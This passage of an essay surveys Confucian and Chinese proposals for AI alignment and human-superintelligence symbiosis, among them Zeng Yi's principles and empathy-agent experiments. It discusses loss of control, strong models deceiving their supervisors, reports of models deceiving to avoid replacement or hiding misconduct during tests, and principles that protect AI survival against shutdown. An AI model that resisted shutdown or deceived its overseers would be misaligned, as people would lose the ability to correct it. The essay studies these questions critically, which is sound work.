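From a Confucian point of view, robot caregivers are good if they give old or disabled people more time with those they love, and bad if they create an illusion of emotional attachment. Bell suggests making such robots ugly rather than cute. In *Just Hierarchy*, he and Wang had imagined a robot so appealing that parents cared more about it than about their own children, and said society should restrict it. Communists would value a robot that let someone do creative things they otherwise could not, such as cooking magnificent meals.

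Bell thinks Confucians can accept AI teachers only as a second choice, where no human teacher is available. A good teacher wins the student's trust, sets an example and joins in rituals such as eating, drinking and singing after class. Communists would accept an AI that helped composers improve their music, as long as it did not discourage human creativity.

These proposals are design targets, and researchers could test some of them quite easily. They could give care robots to some families and not others, and count how often the children visit. Making robots ugly is a less convincing remedy, since people can also grow attached to a voice or to text on a screen. Zhu points out that robots for autistic children often need to look human to be effective. He suggests other ways to stop people trusting a robot too much, such as having it refuse certain tasks to make its limits visible.

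In the essay, none of the three technologies surpasses humans in general ability, and Bell does not discuss what people should do about one that did. Keeping a care robot subordinate depends mostly on good design and good manners, but a superintelligence might not stay subordinate at all.

### If humans lose control

The most obvious objection to Bell and Wang's model is that the principle that machines should serve humans only guides people who can choose what machines do. If a superintelligence escaped human control, the situation would still be wrong under the principle, but the principle would not help anyone live in it. Mencius, by contrast, advised small states on how to live with powerful neighbours.

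Bell and Wang can reply that their theory is meant to prevent this situation, so it does not also have to explain how people should live in it. They could add that people could still judge a machine that ruled them by the standard Bell and Wang apply to relations between states, which requires the strong to benefit the weak. But Chen asks whether the well-being of China's weaker neighbours should depend on China's goodwill, and people under a superintelligence would have nothing but its goodwill to depend on.

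The reply therefore works only if their pro-human organization keeps anyone from building a dangerous machine, because once built, the machine might be able to stop the organization. The organization would be needed while Bell and Wang still expect nothing worse than ethical dilemmas. They published this forecast two years before ChatGPT appeared, and there may be less time than they assumed.

Bell's views on human government also raise a doubt about external control. When Ash (2026) asked him in *Ancient Chinese Politics with Daniel Bell* how best to reduce corruption, Bell compared Xunzi with his student Han Feizi, who relied on strict punishment and fear. Bell is more sympathetic to Xunzi, who thought fear might work for a while but people ruled by it would rebel as soon as they saw a chance. The Qin state, which followed Han Feizi's principles, unified China but lasted only fifteen years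 afterward. Xunzi wanted officials who were sincerely committed to serving the public, even when nobody was watching.

Bell was talking about people, and a machine without feelings would not resent its position. But it could still have aims that its masters obstructed, and then it too might act when it had the chance. If Xunzi's lesson applies to machines, restrictions are a temporary measure, and lasting safety requires a machine that wants to serve.

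### Schwitzgebel's objection to willing servants

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that building such a machine could be seriously wrong. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025), he calls an AI a person if it has moral standing similar to a human's, for example because it is conscious and can suffer and flourish. He calls it safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He argues that an AI person should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression. Safe and aligned systems cannot do this, so he concludes that no AI person should be safe and aligned.

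Schwitzgebel's main example is Klara, the "Artificial Friend" who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* and wants only to help the girl she belongs to. Klara is happy and harms nobody. He still considers it an atrocity to create her, because her makers gave her a humanlike mind without the capacity to value herself as an equal.

The argument depends on the claim that self-respect is good in itself. Schwitzgebel's best support is that everyone agrees it is good to recognize the moral worth of other persons, and it would be odd if the one exception were oneself. He admits that a classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering, could be content with a world full of delighted servants.

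Defenders of AI servants reply that some people happily choose to wash dishes for a living, and that soldiers sometimes give their lives for others. Schwitzgebel answers that the dishwasher can quit if conditions turn bad. A soldier may be admirable for dying to save a child, but would be making a mistake if he died to save the child's left hand. A perfectly safe AI would have to sacrifice itself in either case.

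Schwitzgebel addresses readers with egalitarian and liberal inclinations, but Bell and Wang, who defend some hierarchies, can't ignore him either. They reject caste, and a class of persons whose makers fix them at the bottom for life is a caste. In the family hierarchies they defend, the young eventually take their elders' place, whereas Klara's position would never change. Confucians also have reason to object to her design because they expect a good minister or son to speak up against wrongdoing, and a servant built only to please might never do so.

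Bell and Wang's best reply is that they defend mastery only over machines without feelings, and that people should build no other kind. Schwitzgebel accepts this solution and does not object to a safe and aligned AI that lacks whatever gives a being humanlike moral standing. But nobody knows how to recognize such standing in a machine. He does not expect anyone to settle this in the next twenty years, and calls even a century optimistic. Until then, he says, people should not design AI systems to be safe and aligned unless they know that the systems lack humanlike moral standing.

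Together, the two positions are stricter than either one alone. If engineers could not tell whether a superintelligence would be a person, Schwitzgebel would forbid them to make it a reliable servant, and Bell and Wang would forbid them to build any other kind, so they could not build one at all.

Schwitzgebel thinks people could reasonably set the rule aside if all of humanity were at risk and the only way to save it were to create one safe and aligned superintelligence with a humanlike mind. But in a race, any developer could claim that a more reckless rival was about to put humanity at risk, so this exception might cover the projects the rule was meant to stop.

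### Harmony among humans

For Bell and Wang, harmony is something that people achieve with one another. Yan Ying compared harmony to a soup, and in that comparison their machine would be the pot, not an ingredient or the cook. Confucian ethics would then offer no account of how a superintelligence will treat humans, but humans could use it to decide which machines to refuse. These would be machines that weaken the ties between people, machines that might be persons but are built to serve, and machines that nobody could keep subordinate.

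Other Confucians distinguish less sharply between humans and machines. Zeng Yi wants both to have rights. Angle recommends starting from the *Western Inscription* of Zhang Zai, an eleventh-century Confucian, and thinking of relations throughout the cosmos as degrees of kinship, marked by care and mutual learning. This would give machines a place in the family, though not necessarily an equal one. Bell finds Zhang's metaphysics obscure. Kinship would also do little to protect people if a machine were stronger than they are, whereas refusing to build it would protect them completely, provided that everyone refused.

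Refusal creates a problem for Bell and Wang in particular, because higher communism requires machines that can do most of the necessary work. Some of that work, such as medicine and engineering, takes great intelligence. They need machines capable enough to free people from labour but not to escape supervision. Many narrow systems, each good at one job, might be enough. If only a general intelligence could do all the work, Bell and Wang would have to choose between the communist ideal and human control. The reasoning in their chapter suggests that they should keep control and accept that people will go on working.

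## Zeng Yi's principles for a society shared with superintelligence

Bell and Wang have little advice for people who have already lost control of a superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has been working on such advice since 2018. He expects machines to become more intelligent than humans, and he wants principles under which the two could share a society. His programme is the most developed of those built on harmony, partly because he also studies how to build machines that would follow the principles.

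### From harmonious AI to symbiosis

Zeng began with a set of Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles in 2018. His 2020 slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, contrast human-centred visions of AI with visions centred on ecology or the cosmos, and list "harmonious AI" beside better-known schools such as Stanford's human-centered AI. He traces the idea to Confucius and gives it the motto "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", his version of *Analects* 13.23. The same slide offers the Japanese ideal of *wa* as a parallel and explains it as unity and conformity within a group, which is close to what Yan Ying disliked in Liangqiu Ju.

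Zeng was also the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released with the support of Peking and Tsinghua universities. Most of the fifteen principles would fit in any country's code of AI ethics, such as that developers should serve humanity, control risks and respect privacy, and that researchers should study the long-term risks of superintelligence. The principle "Harmony and Cooperation" concerns institutions and countries, which should avoid a malicious race and deal with AI in the spirit of "Optimizing Symbiosis". Zeng gave the phrase the same meaning in Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), where he hoped that cooperation between organizations and countries would achieve "harmony and optimal symbiosis". A month later, a national expert committee put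 harmony first among its eight principles, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) published in English.

Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, reports in an essay for the British foundation Nesta that Zeng also described optimizing symbiosis as a state in which all forms of life evolve in harmony instead of competing, and that he thought this especially relevant to humans and machines.

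The Chinese word for symbiosis, *gongsheng*, means living and developing together. The Berggruen Institute's China Center has built a philosophy around it, which it calls "co-becoming" in English. Bing Song outlined it in a Tokyo lecture, *Ideas for a Changing World* (2025). It holds that people and things are embedded in each other and constantly shape each other, rather than existing separately first and interacting afterwards. "Things" (*wu*) include tools and machines, and Song counts AI systems as "active" things because they learn, remember and make decisions. She concludes that people should regard them as companions, following Zhang Zai, who called all things his companions.

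Humans and AI probably shape each other already, but so do parasites and their hosts. Because biologists count parasitism as a kind of symbiosis, anyone who recommends symbiosis with a superintelligence has to specify which kind. Zeng tried to do this in 2023.

### Duties for machines and duties for people

In *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), Zeng, Lu and Sun imagine a society with at least nine forms of life, including animals, plants, people with brain implants and digital copies of people. They regard present AI as lifeless information processing, but they would count superintelligence as alive, along with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches humans in every cognitive ability. They set out 22 principles in three lists.

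| Who has the duty | What the principles require |
|---|---|
| AGI and superintelligence | Take natural intelligence as a model; develop consciousness, emotion, empathy and altruism; keep humans safe; respect their privacy; avoid bias against them; help them transform themselves if they want to; follow common morality; obey the law; protect its own existence without endangering others |
| Humans | Respect all life, including artificial life; refrain from doing to other beings what they would not want done to themselves; respect AI's privacy; avoid discrimination; check the beings they create; adapt the law |
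| Both | Respect each other's values, rights and autonomy; respect the diversity of intelligence; cooperate; build trust; promote sustainable symbiosis |

Respect for the diversity of intelligence is probably the most valuable of these principles for the weaker party. It forbids any being to discriminate against another, fool it or take away its choices because of its level of intelligence. This rules out the reading of *Mencius* 3A4 that the greatest available intelligence should rule. The principle of mutual trust adds that more intelligent beings should be the ones to build "communication bridges" and explain themselves at a level the others can understand.

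Both would make good design targets. Researchers could give a model a reason to mislead its users, vary how much the users know about the subject, and check whether it misleads those who know less more often. They could also have the model explain a decision to users and then ask the users to explain it back, which would show whether they had understood it.

Other principles give a superintelligence more freedom than Zeng probably intends. One says that where forms of life cannot understand morality, AGI and superintelligence should take other measures to "regulate and constrain their behaviors". This presumably refers to animals. But a superintelligence that had developed an ethics beyond human understanding could decide that humans cannot understand morality either, and under this principle it should then regulate and constrain them too.

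The principles on survival also favour the machine. Under them, it should protect its own existence unless a legal decision goes against it, and humans should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups for humanity's overall benefit unless the danger to human existence is extreme. This is fair if these machines are living beings with interests. But these rules could make it harder for engineers to switch off a system immediately after catching it deceiving them, particularly since the principles also give AIs a part in writing the laws.

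### Wang Yangming and training by feedback

Developers usually teach language models how to behave through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce answers that get high ratings. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this method misleading and think it cannot produce a moral machine. They explain why with the four-sentence teaching of Wang Yangming (1472–1529), the most influential Confucian of the Ming dynasty.

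Wang taught that the mind in itself has neither good nor evil. Good and evil appear when intentions form, we tell them apart through innate moral knowing, and moral effort consists in doing good and removing evil. Zeng and colleagues apply this to AI. Before training, an AI has neither good nor evil in it. Training on human data gives it both. Feedback from people is then supposed to teach it to tell good from evil. They think this fails because knowing requires understanding, and present systems only process information. The system instead learns the labels that the feedback attaches to good and bad conduct.

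In the 2020 slides, Zeng illustrates the problem with Chinese food-delivery platforms. An algorithm set delivery times on the principle that a rider could go faster if others could, and it fined late riders. Riders risked their lives by breaking traffic rules to keep up. Zeng comments that such systems "do not know what it means to kill people". That is surely true of a scheduling algorithm, but the managers who chose its targets presumably did know what a fatal crash means. The riders still had to race, so understanding harm is evidently not enough to make someone prevent it.

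Wang would have replied that the managers did not really know. He taught the unity of knowledge and action, so a person who seems to know what is right but doesn't do it does not yet know it. This suggests a stricter test for machines than the questionnaires researchers often use. A model that rates deception as wrong and then deceives its user does not, in Wang's sense, know that deception is wrong.

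Wang's ideas give weaker support to the positive side of the argument. He thought people had moral knowing from birth and could recover it by clearing away selfish desires. An untrained network has no moral knowing to recover, so developers would have to put it there. Song quotes a passage in which Wang attributes innate knowing even to tiles and stones, but Wang's point there is that all things form one body with humans, and he did not expect tiles and stones to make moral judgements.

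Zeng and colleagues would begin with a sense of self. They argue that understanding depends on thinking and thinking depends on a self, citing Descartes' "I think, therefore I am". But Descartes concluded that he certainly existed because he was thinking, which does not show that something must be given a self before it can think. The question may not matter much for safety, since a system that plans well enough to outwit people is dangerous whether or not it thinks in Descartes' sense.

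### Oversight from outside, empathy from within

The 2025 paper proposes two kinds of alignment that work together. The first is external oversight. Automated tools would detect where a system's values differ from human ones, identify the cause within the system in terms people can understand, and correct it. Overseers would adjust the safeguards as the system developed and as human values changed, and humans would keep the final decision.

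This final decision gives humans less control if they cannot check the information behind it. Zeng and colleagues warn that a strong model may deceive the weaker models that supervise it. If the superintelligence controls what people's tools report, and people approve whatever the tools report, humans decide only in name. Zeng and colleagues also want the system eventually to redraw its own safety boundaries by reasoning, although they say elsewhere that outside oversight should set red lines that nobody may cross.

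The second kind of alignment would develop inside the machine, in roughly this order:

1. The machine perceives its own body, accumulates experience and notices what its actions cause.
2. It learns to tell itself apart from others.
3. It acquires theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel.
4. It acquires affective empathy, so that another's distress affects it somewhat as its own would.
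5. Empathy gives it altruistic motives and moral intuitions, and moral reasoning grows out of these.

This order comes from an account of how morality evolved in mammals, where a mother's care for her young gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. It also resembles Mencius's picture of compassion growing outwards from the family. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng presents the Confucian exemplary person, the Daoist "true person" and the Buddha as models for the character he hopes AGI and superintelligence will develop.

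The early steps could make a machine more dangerous if the later ones failed. Zeng and colleagues raise this worry about theory of mind, which helps a system understand what people want but also helps it deceive and manipulate them. It is their main reason for insisting on both kinds of alignment. They do not raise it about the sense of self, where it seems at least as serious, because a machine with a self has something to protect. In a January 2026 interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, Zeng cited findings that leading language models already use deception to save themselves when they face replacement, and hide bad conduct when they detect a test.

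Empathy based on the machine's own experience might also mislead it. People understand others' fear of death because they fear death themselves. A machine that could restore itself from a backup might consider death a minor interruption, and so have little sympathy for a human who fears it.

One advantage of the proposal is that people can start on it now. Zeng and colleagues want developers to teach AI a sense of self and empathy while it is weak enough to control, as one would teach a child, and their group has begun experiments with small artificial agents. They expect a machine raised this way to remember its own weakness once it is strong and to feel for less advanced beings. Some powerful people who remember being poor or frightened are kinder for it, but others are resentful, so the memory alone doesn't determine whether a machine would be kind.

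### Ants, animals and the human example

Zeng holds humans partly responsible for how a superintelligence will treat them. According to the 2023 principles, if people cannot live in harmony with existing forms of life, new and more intelligent forms are less likely to be able to live in harmony with people. He illustrated this with ants in a November 2025 lecture, which Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025) summarizes. He said that a generative AI model asked about ants and humans will typically list ways to use ants, as medicine, a jam ingredient or animal feed. He asked his audience whether people who fear what a superintelligence might do to them had ever thought of protecting ants.

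The most plausible link between how people treat other species and how a superintelligence would treat people is that machines learn from what people write. Zeng told People's Daily that the internet stores a great deal of bad human behaviour and that a superintelligence will inevitably learn it. The model's answer about ants is a small piece of evidence for this, since it repeats the human habit of treating other species as supplies. But people have also written against cruelty to animals for more than two thousand years. Models learn from that too, and developers can choose which to reinforce. If learning is the mechanism, changing the training would affect the machine far more than being kinder to ants, because accounts of that kindness would add only a little to an enormous written record.

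A machine might instead use human conduct to justify its own, arguing that humans, who ate less intelligent animals, have no right to complain when a more intelligent being uses them. This would embarrass people, but whoever makes such an argument usually already wants to do what it permits, and a machine that cared about humans would not look for one.

A superintelligence might instead respond to how people had treated it and its predecessors. Song raises this possibility in her lecture, where she pairs the question "Will humans love us back?" with the example of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that relied on strangers to carry it. Vandals in Philadelphia destroyed it in 2015. This is evidence about how people treat robots, but only tests on machines could show whether an AI would return good or bad treatment.

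The ant comparison also leaves out that humans can shape the machine before it becomes stronger than they are. Zeng and colleagues make this point in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on the gorillas, and that humans could stand in the same position towards a superintelligence. They reply that gorillas had no way to shape human behaviour. Humans are therefore in a much better position than ants for as long as they can still shape the machine. Even someone who wanted to protect ants would need to know what that involves, and the title of Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* suggests that this is harder than it sounds.

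### Whether greater intelligence brings greater altruism

The most hopeful claim in the 2023 principles is that a superintelligence will "likely far surpass humans" in empathy and altruism. Zeng and his co-drafters derive this from their definition of superintelligence as exceeding humans in every cognitive ability. They count social intelligence as one of these abilities, and empathy and altruism as parts of social intelligence.

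The argument treats altruism as an ability, but altruism also requires a motive. A superintelligence would presumably be better than any human at knowing what would help someone, but that skill wouldn't by itself make it want to help. A successful swindler also needs to know what his victims feel. The 2025 paper in effect concedes the point when it warns that theory of mind can serve deception. The 2023 principles don't rely on the argument, since they tell developers to build empathy and altruism into AI, which would hardly be necessary if both came with intelligence.

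Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers two better arguments for the same conclusion. The first is that if moral truths are as objective as mathematical ones, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover them. But she points out that recognizing an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it. The second is that moral norms evolve independently wherever intelligent beings need to cooperate, as sharks and dolphins both evolved streamlined bodies. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group. Xunzi's oxen did not benefit from cooperation among their owners, and such a rule would protect humans only if the machines counted them as members of the group.

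Sekatskaya then asks why a machine that could edit itself would keep its moral sense. She compares deleting it to taking a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies, and argues that people who care about babies would refuse the pill. This is nearly Hinton's argument for maternal instincts, and like his it assumes that the machine already has the good motive. She also thinks machines will not keep values such as autonomy and freedom from coercion if people teach them these values without extending the values to machines at all, which supports Zeng's list of duties for humans.

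Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue against expecting AI to become cooperative as developers make it more capable. Developers train AI on fixed data and score it on fixed tests, whereas people, institutions and other machines react to what it does. If a system exploits a pattern in their behaviour, they have a reason to change it, and a more capable system provokes larger and faster changes. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which all the parties settle on arrangements that are good for them, so a single system cannot acquire it just by becoming more intelligent. They cite pricing algorithms that each did their job well but learned, without communicating with each other, to keep prices above the competitive level, at customers' expense.

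Their paper is an argument about how developers build AI, and they did not measure whether more capable models are more or less altruistic. They also allow that a superintelligence trained differently could cooperate very well. Their argument refutes the claim that altruism comes with intelligence, but it does not show that the two conflict.

Even an extremely altruistic machine might not favour humans. The 2023 principles describe at least nine forms of life, and an impartial altruist would care about all of them and might well side with farm animals against the people who eat them. Zeng seems to want a machine that cares about every form of life but a little more about humans, which is closer to graded love than to impartial altruism.

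By 2026 Zeng was presenting his earlier prediction as a hope. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpts his People's Daily interview in English. In it, he says people hope superintelligence will be "super-altruistic" and asks what will happen if it is "super-malevolent" instead.

### Values that both sides may change

Zeng and colleagues call their goal co-alignment, meaning that humans and superintelligence would shape shared values together. They see no reason why a superintelligence should or would keep conventional human values. It could improve on them, and it would ask for privacy, dignity and the right to exist, so humans would have to change too. This proposal comes closer than any other for AI to Chenyang Li's active harmony, in which each party changes the other and no settlement is final.

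Yet the paper also calls for a superintelligence that "remains fundamentally human-centric" while it discards human biases and selfishness. These goals conflict if the machine decides that putting humans first is one of those biases. One could reconcile them by making a few rules permanent, such as protecting human safety, and leaving everything else open to revision, as the paper's red lines suggest. Alignment would then be one-way on the most important questions, and somebody would still have to hold the machine to those rules after it became stronger than humans.

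Humans might also end up changing more than the AI. In his undated slides on living in harmony with AGI, Zeng says that it is hard to align AI with humans but even harder to align humans with the future, because a self-evolving AI adapts easily and human minds evolve slowly. Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, describe how the relationship could go wrong through "reverse value alignment", in which values flow from the machine to people. It begins with deception about values, continues as people hand over authority, and ends in what they call "reverse colonization". People who had been through this might sincerely report that they had grown together with their machines, but their lack of complaint, like Liangqiu Ju's about the Duke of Qi, would not show that the relationship was harmonious.

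One way to test whether alignment is mutual would be to record disagreements and see which side gave way. If a machine sometimes changed its position because of a human argument, and kept the new position when it could have reverted, the alignment would be mutual in some real sense. Researchers could study this in long exchanges between people and current models. But Zeng and colleagues think that AI below the human level cannot design values with people, so by their account the central part of the programme cannot begin until AGI exists.

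They write that there is "no guarantee that AGI and Superintelligence will live in harmony with human". If both sides managed to co-align, the machines would have good reasons to live in harmony with people, but if either side failed, the whole effort would fail. People can work on their own half of co-alignment, but they can only hope that the machine does its half.

This may be why Zeng wants more time. In the interview, which China Daily excerpted in February 2026, he says it is better to slow down a bit and build a solid foundation for safety than to seek quick success and risk an irreversible disaster. He expects training by human feedback to fail for superintelligence, and he calls for an effective international body to coordinate AI governance and prevent an arms race. He also wants safety to be in the machine's "genes", and in the Chinese original he adds that nobody should be able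 to delete it. If the machine could revise its other values together with humans but could never revise this one, it would still have a fixed rule at its core.

### Xia Yonghong on need and recognition

Xia Yonghong, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, reaches a similar position with a different argument in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He thinks AI cannot follow human values without common sense, much of which nobody writes down, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift. Like the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, he thinks humans know what is relevant because they have bodies with needs. On this view, a superintelligence would need a fragile body that it had to maintain, and would develop its own values as a result. Language models have learned a lot of common sense from text alone, which weakens the argument that AI needs a body for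 common sense. But a machine could acquire its own aims without a body, so his question about how to live with it still needs an answer.

Xia proposes "value symbiosis", which has two principles. One is mutual benefit, meaning that humans and machines each do better when the other flourishes. To achieve this, he would give them separate niches, since species that depend on the same resources tend to drive each other out. Designers could make machines prefer deserts and leave the sunny plains to people. Machines would carry bricks and sweep floors while people wrote poems and did philosophy. Their skills would also be complementary, with machines processing data and humans generating the machines' electricity.

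He sees that this works only while the machines need people, so he says humans must not let a superintelligence master the production of all resources or become more general in its abilities than they are. But a machine kept within these limits would not be a superintelligence, so his first principle becomes a reason not to build one. A machine that depended on humans for electricity would also have a motive to take over the power stations.

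Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, so a superintelligence with limited time could leave some tasks to humans and concentrate on those where its advantage was greatest. But humans need land, food and energy, and their work would have to be worth more to the superintelligence than those resources. Farmers stopped keeping most of their horses after the tractor arrived, even though the horses could still do useful work.

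The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to question the assumption that a powerful AI would turn its power against humans. Wang and Ma's *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* uses the same fields to argue that a harmonious society of humans and AI is possible. Very unequal species can benefit each other, as when humans look after the honeybees that pollinate their crops. But beekeepers also decide where the bees live, which queens breed and how much honey the colony keeps, and humans might stop looking after bees if someone invented a cheaper way to pollinate crops.

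Sekatskaya tries to make cooperation worthwhile for a machine that needs no human labour. She thinks a superintelligence would attack humans mainly because they could switch it off, so she wants people to make deletion a crime and give AIs ownership of their own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and of the computers they run on. Secure machines would have less reason to risk a takeover, and if one tried, the others would help to stop it. This could matter a great deal while humans can still delete a machine, but once they can't, their promise not to would have no value to it. The machines might go on policing one another, but nothing in the arrangement requires them to extend that protection to humans.

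When one side needs nothing, only Xia's other principle, mutual recognition, still applies. It asks humans and machines to acknowledge each other's intrinsic value as well as their usefulness. Xia includes it because need is not enough to keep the peace even among people, who also go to war over religion and ideology. He adds that recognition requires a shared world. A society can honour a poet only if its members think poetry is worth writing. Machines would need enough empathy and shared experience with humans to understand why human purposes matter to the people who have them.

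Zeng wants to develop much the same capacity from a sense of self, and Xia does not explain how to build it. Xia concludes that people must either stop innovating or press on and accept the risks, and that hesitation is useless. Zeng's advice to go slowly seems wiser as long as nobody knows how to give a machine this capacity or how to tell whether a machine has it.

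## Attempts to train care for others into machines

Zeng hopes for machines that feel for weaker beings, and Xia for machines that recognize why human purposes matter. Designing for either property requires a task in which a machine that has it would act measurably differently from one that doesn't. Harmony is too broad to define such a task, but making a sacrifice to rescue someone is specific enough. Zeng's group has used rescue tasks since at least 2022, when *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* described an agent on a small grid that detected when others' false beliefs put them in danger and stepped in to help.

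Two later studies are more important to the group's programme. In their 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues cite both as early demonstrations that empathy can give a machine moral intuition and moral reasoning.

### Catching another's distress

In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to make one agent feel another's distress as its own. Their spiking neural network, whose units exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do, has about 16,000 parameters (adjustable weights), while large language models have billions.

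Agent A first wanders around a grid that contains dangers. When it runs into one, its "negative emotion" neurons fire and its colour changes from green to red. The network strengthens connections between neurons that fire in close succession, so it links the emotion with the colour. When A later sees agent B turn red, this link makes A's own emotion neurons fire.

These neurons suppress a group of simulated dopamine neurons, which supply part of A's reward. At each step *t*, the algorithm compares the dopamine neurons' firing rate *S* with a running prediction *P*:

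δ(*t*) = *S*(*t*) − *P*(*t*)

*P*(*t* + 1) = *P*(*t*) + 0.2 δ(*t*)

total reward = reward for A's own task + 30 δ(*t*)

When A reaches the square that makes B safe, B turns green, A's emotion neurons stop firing, and its dopamine rises above the predicted level. A learns to help B because helping relieves A's own discomfort.

In the main test, A earned 10 points for reaching its own goal and lost 1 for every step, so a detour to help B lowered its score. The researchers varied A's empathy by inhibiting some of its emotion neurons, and measured it by how strongly the rest still fired. At 95% empathy, A helped in every episode once training had settled. At 70% it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 20% or below it never helped. Highly empathic agents helped no matter how far away the rescue square was, while moderately empathic ones helped mainly when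 it was close.

Zhao and colleagues note that more empathic people also give more weight to others' interests. In the model, though, this correlation is almost built in, because the empathy level sets the size of the reward for helping. By their measure, A began to help once relief made up about 47% of the combined reward, or about 9 when its own goal was worth 10. The researchers also chose the multiplier of 30 so that the agent would never remain indifferent to others in distress. A sacrificed little by helping, since it could still collect its 10 after the detour.

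The second test was a game with three agents and ten snowdrifts. Whenever one agent cleared a drift, all three received 6, but the agent that cleared it lost 4. Each agent therefore gained more when another cleared a drift, but it still gained 2 by clearing one that the others would have left.

| Method | Average number of drifts cleared |
|---|---|
| DQN, a standard learning algorithm with no social motive | 4.28 |
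| Empathic DQN, which imagines itself in the other's position | 4.59 |
| Inequity aversion, which makes unequal rewards unpleasant | 6.2 |
| Prosocial agents, which share their rewards in training | 6.71 |
| Zhao and colleagues' empathic network | 8.5 |

With its empathy set to zero, the empathic network cleared only 0.29 drifts, far fewer than DQN, which also has no empathy. The methods must therefore differ in more than empathy, so the rise from 0.29 to 8.5 within one network is better evidence of empathy's effect than the comparison with DQN. Agents with 75% empathy cleared fewer drifts when their partner was fully empathic, because they left more of the work to it.

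An empathic agent is easy to exploit. Zhao and colleagues had B fake distress half the time, and in ten trials A answered 63 false alarms as well as 124 real ones and reached its own goal only four times. When they had A check B's surroundings as well as its colour, A stopped falling for the trick, which they admit was crude. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) protects its agents differently, by making gifts depend on the relationships the agents have learned. This is closer to graded love, but it might not help humans much if they had little to offer a superintelligence in return.

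A's reward depends on B's colour, so A is like someone who rescues a child at a well only because he dislikes the sound of its cries, which is one of the motives Mencius ruled out in his example. In this grid, A can turn B green only by making it safe, but a more capable machine might find a way to change B's colour while leaving it in danger.

The group also tried the idea on two small humanoid Nao robots. One robot learned to associate the forced bending of its arm with pain. When someone bent the other robot's arm, the first called out, "Stop it!" The researchers fed the second robot's joint signals directly into the first robot's perception network, so the first robot did not see the injury.

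### Breaking the vat

In a story taught to Chinese children, the future historian Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a playmate who has fallen in. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, turned the story into a test on a seven-by-five grid. The agent can move, wait or smash every vat next to it. It earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 per step, but receives no outside reward for saving anyone or for sparing a vat. If it walks into a vat, it is stuck until the episode ends.

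The agent gets its concern for others from what the researchers call self-imagination. As it explores, it estimates how well it could do from each position under 30 randomly generated reward functions. Each of these stands for a goal that somebody might have. A position inside a vat is bad for nearly all of them, because nobody can get anywhere from there. For each imagined goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The algorithm uses these values to calculate two terms:

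damage = average over *i* of |min(0, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅))|

empathy = average over *i* of (*Q*ᵢ(*s*ₒ, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*ₒ, ∅))

The damage term counts only losses, measured from the agent's own situation. The empathy term applies the same estimates to the other's situation, *s*ₒ, and counts gains as well. The agent learns from its ordinary reward minus the weighted damage plus the weighted empathy, rescaled by the average of the two weights. With this design, the agent does not have to know what the trapped person wants, since freedom from the vat helps with almost any goal.

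Tong and colleagues trained agents in six layouts for 10,000 episodes each and removed the terms one at a time. These are the results for three of the layouts.

| What the agent learned from | Person in a vat on its route: rescued | Person in a vat off its route: rescued | Empty vat on its route: left whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 98.7% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Own task and damage | 0.3% | 0% | 99.5% |
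| Own task and empathy | 100% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

When the vat was in its way, the agent with no concern for anyone rescued the person 98.7% of the time, because it was taking a shortcut. When the vat stood to one side, it never rescued anyone. Anyone who had watched it only in the first layout would have called it a reliable rescuer.

The agent that learned only to avoid damage left people in the vats in every layout. This supports the objection that Li's no-hurting principle falls far short of compassion. Empathic DQN did better, but it mostly saved people close to its route.

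Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the environment is too simple and that their mechanism does not require the agent to understand morality. The board has 35 squares, the agent sees all of it, and the trapped person never moves. The group's 2025 paper describes this as moral reasoning, which goes beyond the evidence. The agent also judges people's situations only by its own experience, so it would smash the vat even if the person inside had climbed in to bathe.

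### Language models and Confucian values

Language models have an advantage over these agents because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people want and what hurts them. Some researchers have tried to give them something like the shared neurons in the Zhao study by training a model's internal representation of itself to be more like its representation of others. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) acknowledges that such training can produce behaviour that looks aligned, but criticizes the method for resting mostly on intuition and for requiring researchers to locate the two representations correctly.

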